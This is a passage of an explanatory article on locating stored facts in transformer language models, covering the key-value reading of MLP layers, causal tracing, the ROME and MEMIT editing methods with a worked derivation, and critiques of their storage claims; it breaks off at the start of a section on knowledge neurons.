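# Locating stored facts in neural network parameters, and the causal tests of such claims

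## How a transformer recalls a fact, and what a storage claim says

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", even a fairly small one continues with "Paris". The model learns such facts in training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the predictions improve but doesn't record which numbers bear on which fact. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain neural networks by their inner workings, have put much effort into finding where in a network a given fact is stored. Some place it in a band of layers, some in a handful of neurons, and some in directions that run across a whole matrix of weights. Others doubt that a single fact has a location at all. The search also has a practical motive. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that methods that rewrite single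 facts could correct a model's errors and keep it up to date.

The evidence that a fact is stored in a particular part of a network is mostly causal. Researchers delete, restore or rewrite that part and check whether the network's answer changes. What the result shows depends on how the network produces the answer and on what "stored" means.

Hase and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The example here is (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). As a working definition, a model has the fact if it completes a prompt containing the subject and relation with the correct object. A locus is the part of the network where someone claims the fact is stored, which may be a layer, a neuron, a set of weights or a direction in weight space.

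### From the prompt to "Paris"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. From then on, every token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the stream to an addressable memory that the parts of the network write to and read from.

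Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions, so information from "Tower" can reach "in", where the model predicts the next token. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately through a wide set of neurons. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

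To rank "Paris" first, the network has to combine the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" into a representation of one landmark, add information about the landmark's location to the residual stream, move that information to the final position, and favour the city over the tower's height or builder. Much of the dispute is about which parts of the network carry out which steps.

Every part adds its output to the stream, so the final logits are also close to a sum of contributions. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure an experiment by the logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Probabilities are a worse measure because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

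### The MLP layer as keys and values

Much of the storage debate concerns the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Without its bias terms, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, f(W_{\text{up}}^{\top} x)$$

where $x$ is the vector that the layer reads at one position and $f$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Write $k_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{up}}$ and $v_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, one pair for each of the layer's $n$ neurons. The same equation then reads

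$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The second form is equivalent to the first but easier to interpret. Each neuron compares $x$ with its own input vector $k_i$, and the closer the match, the more of its output vector $v_i$ it adds to the stream. If some $k_i$ matched only the stream just after "Eiffel Tower", and its $v_i$ raised the logit of "Paris", that neuron would store the Eiffel Tower's location in the most literal sense.

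Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the input vectors keys and the output vectors values, and tested whether these names fit a trained model. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in total, found the 25 stretches of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text that ended in "substitutes". In higher layers the patterns depended on meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

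To read the values, Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of output words, as if it were the final vector of the stream. They then checked whether the top word was the one that had followed the key's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate of agreement rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% that random guessing would give.

The same experiments count against the simplest view, that each fact is stored in one neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top word did match, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. The entries Geva and colleagues found in this memory are patterns such as "ends in *substitutes*", and they did not look for triples like the one about the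 Eiffel Tower. Their evidence is also correlational, because they removed words from the input but never removed a neuron from the model.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the key-value reading, and gives the usual number of neurons in a layer as four times the length of the residual vector. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) compare two versions of this reading in *KnowledgeDebugger*. In the per-neuron version, each neuron has its own key and value, as described above. In the per-layer version, the key is the whole list of activations $f(W_{\text{up}}^{\top} x)$, and $W_{\text{down}}$ as a whole maps it to a value. A pattern across thousands of neurons can then identify the Eiffel Tower, even if no single neuron is about it. The two versions predict different results when one neuron is deleted. If that neuron holds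 the fact, the model should lose the answer, but if the key is spread over thousands of neurons, the deletion should have little effect. ROME, an editing method discussed in the next section, is based on the per-layer version.

### Parameters and activations

The vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ consist of parameters, or weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. The stream $x$ and the numbers $a_i$ are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. If the model can answer the same question in a new conversation, the fact must be in the parameters, because nothing else carries over. But many of the best-known experiments act on activations, so using them to support a claim about parameters requires a further argument.

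An activation is hard to trace to particular weights because it depends on every layer below it. Suppose that copying the output of layer 15 from an undisturbed run into a disturbed one restores the answer "Paris". The weights of layer 15 may have supplied the city, or layer 9 may have supplied it and layer 15 merely passed it on. Both are possible because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, the copied activation already reflects the undisturbed computation of every earlier layer.

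The layer that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, points to can also change with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues ran causal tracing on GPT2-XL, an older 48-layer model. The trace pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are a few hand-picked prompts, and the traces did tend to fall in the same region of the network. But the model's weights were the same for every prompt, so either several layers hold the fact or the trace measures something besides storage.

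If a ReLU neuron has an activation of zero on a prompt, it has no effect on anything downstream, so an experiment on that prompt gives no information about what the neuron's output weights do on other prompts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that the usual activation-based methods approximate a network with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to tell from them which weights to change. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) similarly argues that such methods mainly describe what information the activations represent. The criticism favors the methods that both papers promote, which take the weights apart directly, but I see no good answer to it.

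### Three interventions and what they test

*Ablation* removes a locus's contribution. The experimenter sets its output to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on some other input, then runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and checks whether "Paris" is still the top prediction. The method is imprecise because the answer depends on the prompt being in English, about a location and about this landmark, and ablation disrupts the processing of whichever of these the locus handles.

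*Activation patching* allows a choice among them. For the running example, adapting the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda describe:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP layer with the saved one.
3. See how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for the other layers.

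The prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching shows which activations carry that difference. If the second prompt were a French version of the first, patching would show which activations carry the language instead.

*Model editing* changes chosen weights for good, so that the model now completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with, say, "Rome". Hase and colleagues score an edit by the share of the possible gain that it achieves:

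$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that takes "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.9.

Researchers use four terms to describe these tests and their results. A locus is *necessary* if recall fails when it alone is removed. Layer 15, for example, is necessary if the model can't produce "Paris" without it. A locus is *sufficient* if restoring or inserting it alone brings recall back, as when patching layer 15's output into the Colosseum run makes the model produce "Paris". An intervention is *specific* if it changes the target fact and leaves others intact, so that after the edit the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still places the Louvre in Paris. A *single-locus intervention* changes one locus at a time and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, as when a researcher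 ablates layer 12 and restores it before ablating layer 13.

A layer can be sufficient for recalling a fact without being necessary, and vice versa. If layers 12 and 20 can each supply "Paris" without the other, either is sufficient and neither is necessary, so an experimenter who ablates one layer at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the answer needs a contribution from both, each is necessary, and restoring only one does not recover the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use these cases, an OR gate and an AND gate, to show why patching intact activations into a corrupted run can identify different components than patching corrupted activations into an intact run.

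Specificity is hard to achieve because of *superposition*, which means that networks can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "is in French") than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Let $f_1$ be 1 when the text is about the Eiffel Tower and 0 otherwise, and let $f_2$ do the same for cricket. A positive $h$ then means the tower and a negative $h$ means cricket, and the scheme fails only when both come up together and cancel out. If each appears independently in one text in a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand texts, so sharing causes few errors as long as features are rare. A neuron that responds to several things is not proof of superposition, since even features with perfectly separate directions can look mixed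 when those directions do not line up with the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks and cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". If superposition also applies to stored facts, the weights used to recall facts about the Eiffel Tower are also used for unrelated facts, and an ablation or edit aimed at the tower will damage the others.

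### Taking part, changing the answer, holding the information

The word "stored" is often used for three different claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is *participation*, meaning that the locus takes part in recall. Finding the information at the locus is not enough to show this. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples, which would not show that the pond uses the word. The second claim is *control*, meaning that changing the locus changes the answer. The strongest is *storage*, meaning that the locus holds the information needed to recall the fact. One interpretation is that if the training text had put the tower in Rome, the weights at the locus would have been different, and this difference would explain the different answer.

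A component that every answer depends on can satisfy participation and control without storing the fact. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a single weight in Mistral-7B to zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.08 to infinity, and its score on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, which is about chance. Perplexity collapsed similarly in four other models after they zeroed between two and six weights. Size alone does not identify such weights, since zeroing two of the largest in five further models had no measurable effect. With its weight zeroed, Mistral-7B is unlikely to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, so the weight takes part in recall and changing it changes the answer. But the weight is a single number, and the model depends on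 it just as much for facts about the Colosseum or for a sentence with no facts in it. Subramanian and colleagues liken these weights to fixed amplifiers.

That breakdown is too general to be mistaken for the loss of one fact. Swapping the entries for "Paris" and "Rome" in the unembedding matrix has a subtler effect. The model now puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, fluently and with high confidence, though every earlier layer computes exactly what it did before. In this case, a specificity test shows that the swap changed more than one fact, because the model now puts the Louvre in Rome as well.

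Specificity, though, depends on which other facts one tests. Suppose a locus only combines "Eiffel" and "Tower" into one landmark. Ablating it would stop the model from recalling the tower's city, height and builder, but not the Louvre's city. An experimenter who tested only the two cities would wrongly conclude that the ablation had removed a single fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searches for neurons of roughly this kind, using prompts that keep the entity and vary the question, and treats them as possible points of access to what the model knows about that entity. To tell access from storage, an experimenter needs to test both the same relation for other landmarks and other facts about the same tower.

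## The case for middle layers: causal tracing and rank-one editing

The claim that a language model stores facts in its middle MLP layers goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). On their account, the middle MLP layers add what the model knows about a subject to the residual stream while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. In the running example, the model would retrieve "Paris" at the token "Tower", before it processes the words that specify which fact about the subject is needed.

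"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents two kinds of evidence that middle layers store facts. Causal tracing disrupts the model's activations, then tests which ones bring back the original answer when restored. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) then changes the weights at the location found by tracing, to test whether a new fact can be stored there.

### Causal tracing step by step

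Where the patching procedure of the previous section used a second landmark, causal tracing uses random noise. It needs three runs on the same prompt:

1. *Clean run.* The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves every hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, which is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$.
2. *Corrupted run.* The experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject tokens, "Eiffel Tower", before the first layer reads them. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Paris" drops.
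3. *Restored run.* The noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the saved clean one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Let $P[o]$, $P_*[o]$ and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ be the probability of the correct object $o$ in the three runs. The total effect (TE) of the noise and the indirect effect (IE) of the restored state are

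$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The indirect effect is zero if restoring that state does nothing, and it equals the total effect if restoring that single vector undoes all the damage. The experimenter repeats the third run for every token and layer and averages the results over many facts.

In the previous section's terms, causal tracing tests sufficiency, not necessity. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) likewise describes it as a search for the parts of the representation "sufficient to retrieve the correct output".

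### What the traces showed

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete. The model gave the correct object an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring hidden states had strong effects in two places, the last token of the prompt in the late layers and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The late-layer effect is expected because the model reads its prediction from there. At the last subject token, restoring the single hidden state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the probability lost to the noise.

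Since a hidden state also carries the output of every earlier layer, Meng and colleagues next restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighboring layers together, from four below the center of the window to five above it. Restoring MLP outputs this way at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

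The most informative experiment blocks one path through the network. Suppose restoring the clean state at "Tower" in an early layer brings "Paris" back. That state might already contain the city, or it might contain only the identity of the landmark, which later MLP layers use to look up the city. To separate these cases, Meng and colleagues restored the clean state but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so that the restored state could not change them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs in the same way produced no such transition. The effect of a low-layer state therefore depends on the middle MLP layers, unlike the effect of a state above them.

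This partly addresses the concern that a restored layer only passes on what an earlier layer supplied. It does not show whether the middle layers supply the city or only put the landmark's name together, because freezing them would have the same effect either way.

The pattern is an average, and some facts depart from it. In an appendix to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the decisive token for the maker of Windows Media Player is "Windows", not "Player", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi". Traces of four other models, from GPT-2 Medium with a few hundred million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, show a similar early site, though it peaks at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers also has a visible effect at the last subject token, a possible sign, according to the appendix, that attention weights store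 part of the association.

Meng and colleagues formed the localized factual association hypothesis from these traces. It holds that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs stored properties of it, that these outputs add up in the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a researcher should be able to pick one such layer and write a new fact into it, which is what ROME does.

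### Deriving the ROME edit

ROME changes one matrix, the output matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ of a single MLP layer, written $W$ below. On the per-layer reading of keys and values, the key $k$ is the list of neuron activations at a token and the value is $Wk$. Put all the keys that the layer has to deal with into the columns of a matrix $K$, and the values that should come out into the columns of $V$. The derivation assumes that training has found the $W$ with the smallest squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$. Such a $W$ satisfies the normal equations

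$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

Now let $k_*$ be the key for the Eiffel Tower and $v_*$ a value that makes the model answer "Rome". The edited matrix $\hat W$ should map $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and otherwise disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

This is a standard problem, least squares with an equality constraint. Its Lagrangian, with a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$, is

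$$L(\hat W, \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 - \Lambda^{\top} (\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives $\hat W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the normal equations removes $V$, and with $C = K K^{\top}$ what remains is $(\hat W - W)\, C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Hence

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\, (C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

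where the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$. The change to $W$ is a column times a row, so it has rank one. For any other key $k$, the output moves by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k$. A key for which that number is zero gives the same output as before.

Because $V$ has dropped out, the editor needs only $C$, which describes how the layer's keys are distributed, and not a list of what the layer already stores. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 token positions in Wikipedia articles.

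The remaining step is to choose $k_*$ and $v_*$. For $k_*$, they ran the model on short random openings followed by the subject's name and averaged the neuron activations at the last subject token. For $v_*$, they kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent on the layer's output vector at that token to find a vector that makes "Rome" likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in". They also penalized changes to the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model would still describe the subject as a tower.

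### A worked example with two neurons

Take an MLP layer with two neurons that writes to a stream of two numbers. The first number favors "Paris" and the second favors "Rome". The key for the Eiffel Tower is $k_E = (1, 0)$ and the key for the Louvre is $k_L = (1, 1)$, so the two landmarks share a neuron. Both should produce the value $(1, 0)$, and this matrix achieves that:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

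To move the tower to Rome, set $k_* = k_E$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The first attempt might be to ignore $C$ and change $W$ along $k_E$ itself. This gives

$$W + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The tower's key now produces $(0, 1)$, as intended, but so does the key for the Louvre. Both landmarks have moved to Rome. ROME avoids this by taking into account how the keys overlap:

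$$C = k_E k_E^{\top} + k_L k_L^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} k_E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector $(1, -1)$ has a product of 1 with the tower's key and 0 with the Louvre's. So $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$, and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

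Now $\hat W k_E = (0, 1)$, which is Rome, and $\hat W k_L = (1, 0)$, which is still Paris.

The separation is perfect only because there are as many neurons as landmarks. If we add Notre-Dame, with the key $(2, 1)$ and the old value $(2, 0)$, and recompute $C$ with all three keys, the edit still moves the tower to Rome. But the Louvre's output shifts from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.5, -0.5)$, and Notre-Dame's from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$. Paris is still the top answer for both, so a test of only the top answer would miss these changes. A real layer has thousands of neurons but has to handle far more keys, so some leakage of this kind is unavoidable.

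### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 records from zsRE, a set of factual questions. The edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to the edited prompt in 99.8% of cases and to a paraphrase in 88.1%. Its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. But ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well. The unrelated facts were also picked at random, which makes them a weak test of side effects, because an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects.

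They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which the model initially assigns a low probability. It has three main scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts. The neighborhood score measures specificity as the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true object remains more probable than the new one. For an edit about the Eiffel Tower, a similar subject would be the Louvre. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. The MEND method trains a second network to predict the weight changes.

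| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighborhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method could make the model repeat the new statement, but only ROME carried it over to other wordings while leaving most neighboring facts unchanged. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, ROME scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for other wordings and 78.9% for neighboring facts. An editing method based on knowledge neurons, the subject of the next section, reached an efficacy of only 28.7% on GPT-2 XL.

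The scores somewhat overstate the edits' success, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one and need not be the model's top answer. The edited models' generated text is better evidence that an edit can affect more than the sentence used to make it. In one sample in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland, and the model then described its surroundings as including "the stunning Loch Lomond", though the edit had not mentioned a lake. Other samples were less coherent. After an edit that made Microsoft the creator of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

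In the key test of the storage claim, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at each combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and their transfer to paraphrases peaked at layer 18, near the center of the MLP effect in the traces. Edits at other tokens either failed to carry over to paraphrases or also changed the model's answers about related subjects. Tracing activations and editing weights thus seemed to identify the same region, and Meng and colleagues concluded that they accurately understood both where and how the model stores factual associations. The agreement holds for averages over many facts, but Hase and colleagues later found that it breaks down for individual facts, as a later section discusses.

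### MEMIT: thousands of edits across several layers

ROME makes one edit at a time, and applying it repeatedly soon damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads each one across several layers. They traced 501 facts in GPT-J, repeated the tracing with MLP outputs frozen, and chose to edit layers 3 to 8, the whole range in which the MLPs mattered.

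Within a layer, MEMIT drops the demand that the new key produce exactly the new value. It minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs together. With the new keys in the columns of $K_1$ and the new values in those of $M_1$, the change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = R\, K_1^{\top} \left( C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top} \right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W K_1$$

Here $R$ is the difference between the new values and the outputs of the current weights, and $C_0$ corresponds to $C$ in ROME, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the old associations are preserved. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective of preserving old pairs while memorizing new ones. ROME enforces memorization as an equality constraint, while MEMIT relaxes it to a least-squares term, which lets it solve for a batch of edits in one step.

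To divide a fact among layers 3 to 8, MEMIT first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer, then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, layer 5 a quarter of what is then left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so each layer contributes about the same amount. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each edit because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

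With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbors, down from 83.5% before editing. In the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. ROME performed well up to about 10 successive edits but was degrading at 32. After 10,000, it scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than choosing at random between the old object and the new one.

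MEMIT's advantage shrinks when edits are made one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact examples. The neighborhood score declined steadily, as it did with ROME, meaning that edits increasingly affected other facts. But the model lost only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, and a single bad edit was less likely to disable it.

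These results fit the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, since a new fact can be written into one layer or split equally across six. They fit less well with the idea that a fact is stored in one exact location.

### How much depends on the noise and the window

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, and they described their account of the mechanism as a hypothesis. Some later descriptions make stronger claims. For example, an appendix of *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* introduces causal tracing as a way "to identify where facts are stored within a network". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) did not treat the hypothesis as established and repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with different settings.

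Zhang and Nanda first changed the corruption method. They swapped the landmark for another instead of adding noise, as in the earlier Colosseum example, which keeps the prompt a normal sentence. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts of equal length. Restoring five neighboring MLP layers at the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely noticeable one with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

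The likely reason is that noise not only hides the subject but also gives the network vectors unlike any that occurred in training, so later components may stop working normally. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in a different task, where GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Certain attention heads normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After noise, they split it between the two, 0.26 to 0.21, whereas after replacement they behaved as usual with the names swapped. This evidence is indirect because it comes from another task and a smaller model. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic problems they found the reverse, with replacement giving the sharper peak.

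Meng and colleagues had checked their results against other corruptions, including uniform noise, noise that matched the statistics of real token vectors, and extra noise on the token after the subject. They found the same pattern each time. But all of these are kinds of noise, so the checks could not have revealed a problem that noise itself causes.

The claim about the *last* subject token also depends on the measure of success. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the tokens in the middle of the subject. Measured by probability, the last token's total effect was 1.74 times as large as the middle tokens' under noise and 4.33 times as large under replacement. Measured by logit difference, the ratios fell to 0.77 and 1.22, so the middle tokens had the larger effect under noise.

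Their third concern was the use of a window of layers. When they restored single MLP layers, they found at most a weak peak, at layer 15. They then compared restoring neighboring layers together with restoring each alone and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, joint restoration produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. The layers may perform a computation together that none can do alone, which would fit Meng and colleagues' account of information that accumulates. Alternatively, restoring a block of layers may only stop corrupted information from flowing through it. In either case, the effect comes from restoring the whole window, so a peak reported "at layer 17" refers to a stretch of ten layers.

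Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the subject, from spoofing, in which the replacement misleads the rest of the network. To reduce spoofing, they replaced the subject's vectors with a constant vector, trained so that the restored component could recover as much of the answer as possible. On GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise, while recovery for windows centered on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The effects of single attention layers also became visible, with layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8%. A cleaner corruption can therefore make an effect look more local than noise does. These figures concern attention late in the network, so they do not resolve the doubts about the MLP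 peak at the subject.

The pattern also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLP layers did. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the tracing on models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. The peak stayed in the same place but was lower, because recall in these models involves more layers and positions.

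*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP layer into many smaller networks and use only a few of them per token. Its search identified one expert in layer 44 of a Qwen3 model. Its noise check is stricter than the earlier ones in one respect, because it keeps that layer and expert fixed and varies only the strength of the noise, so changing the noise cannot change which location is tested.

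### Edits that work in one direction

After a ROME edit, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but it may not name the Eiffel Tower when the prompt starts from Rome. Meng and colleagues themselves noted that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues reported the same for MEMIT, using Tim Cook and the CEO of Apple as their example.

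In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured how often edits fail when the question is reversed. In one example, the edit makes Paris the capital of England, and the reverse question is "What is the capital of England?" They kept only cases in which the unedited model answered the reverse question correctly, here with London, so the reverse score before editing was zero. In LLaMA-3 8B, ROME succeeded in 98.69% of cases in the forward direction and 0.24% in reverse, while MEMIT succeeded in 97.72% and 0.19%. On the reverse question, most editing methods did not raise the probability of the new answer and barely changed that of the old one.

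The location of the Eiffel Tower requires an easier test, because many landmarks are in Rome and a question that starts from the city has no single right answer. For relations like this, Xu and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, and the model edited with ROME answered 44.66% correctly. The model did better on these questions, possibly because they name the subject.

Most of this follows from the algebra. A ROME edit changes the layer's output for a key $k$ in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k$, where $k_*$ is the key produced when the model has just read "Eiffel Tower". A prompt about Rome that never mentions the tower produces other keys, for which the product is close to zero, so the model behaves almost as if it had not been edited. The edit does not change the weights that lead the model to recommend Roman landmarks after the word "Rome". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language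 Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between what an architecture can represent and what a given query can reach. Its editing method installs keys from both sides of the statement.

Even without editing, a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer when asked about B, a failure known as the reversal curse. If training creates separate entries for the two directions, then a ROME edit that changes only one of them is faithful to how the model stores facts, and its one-sidedness does not show that ROME changes a response and leaves the fact alone. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) offers some support for this. It studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse and found little sign that the resulting models use one representation for both directions. Its measurements were consistent with two distinct entries.

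However, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models on a dataset of relations and found that some linked a relation and its inverse internally rather than storing them as separate entries. In those models, an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse and to other facts that follow from it. In models without this structure, it did not. Whether an edit carries over therefore depends on the model as well as the editing method, and the same rank-one change could revise a fact in one network but only the reply to a particular prompt in another.

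## The case for single neurons

A ROME edit identifies the Eiffel Tower by a pattern of activations across thousands of neurons. The per-neuron view of the MLP layer is the stronger claim that a handful of neurons, perhaps only one, hold the fact, and that a researcher can find them and switch them off.

### Knowledge neurons

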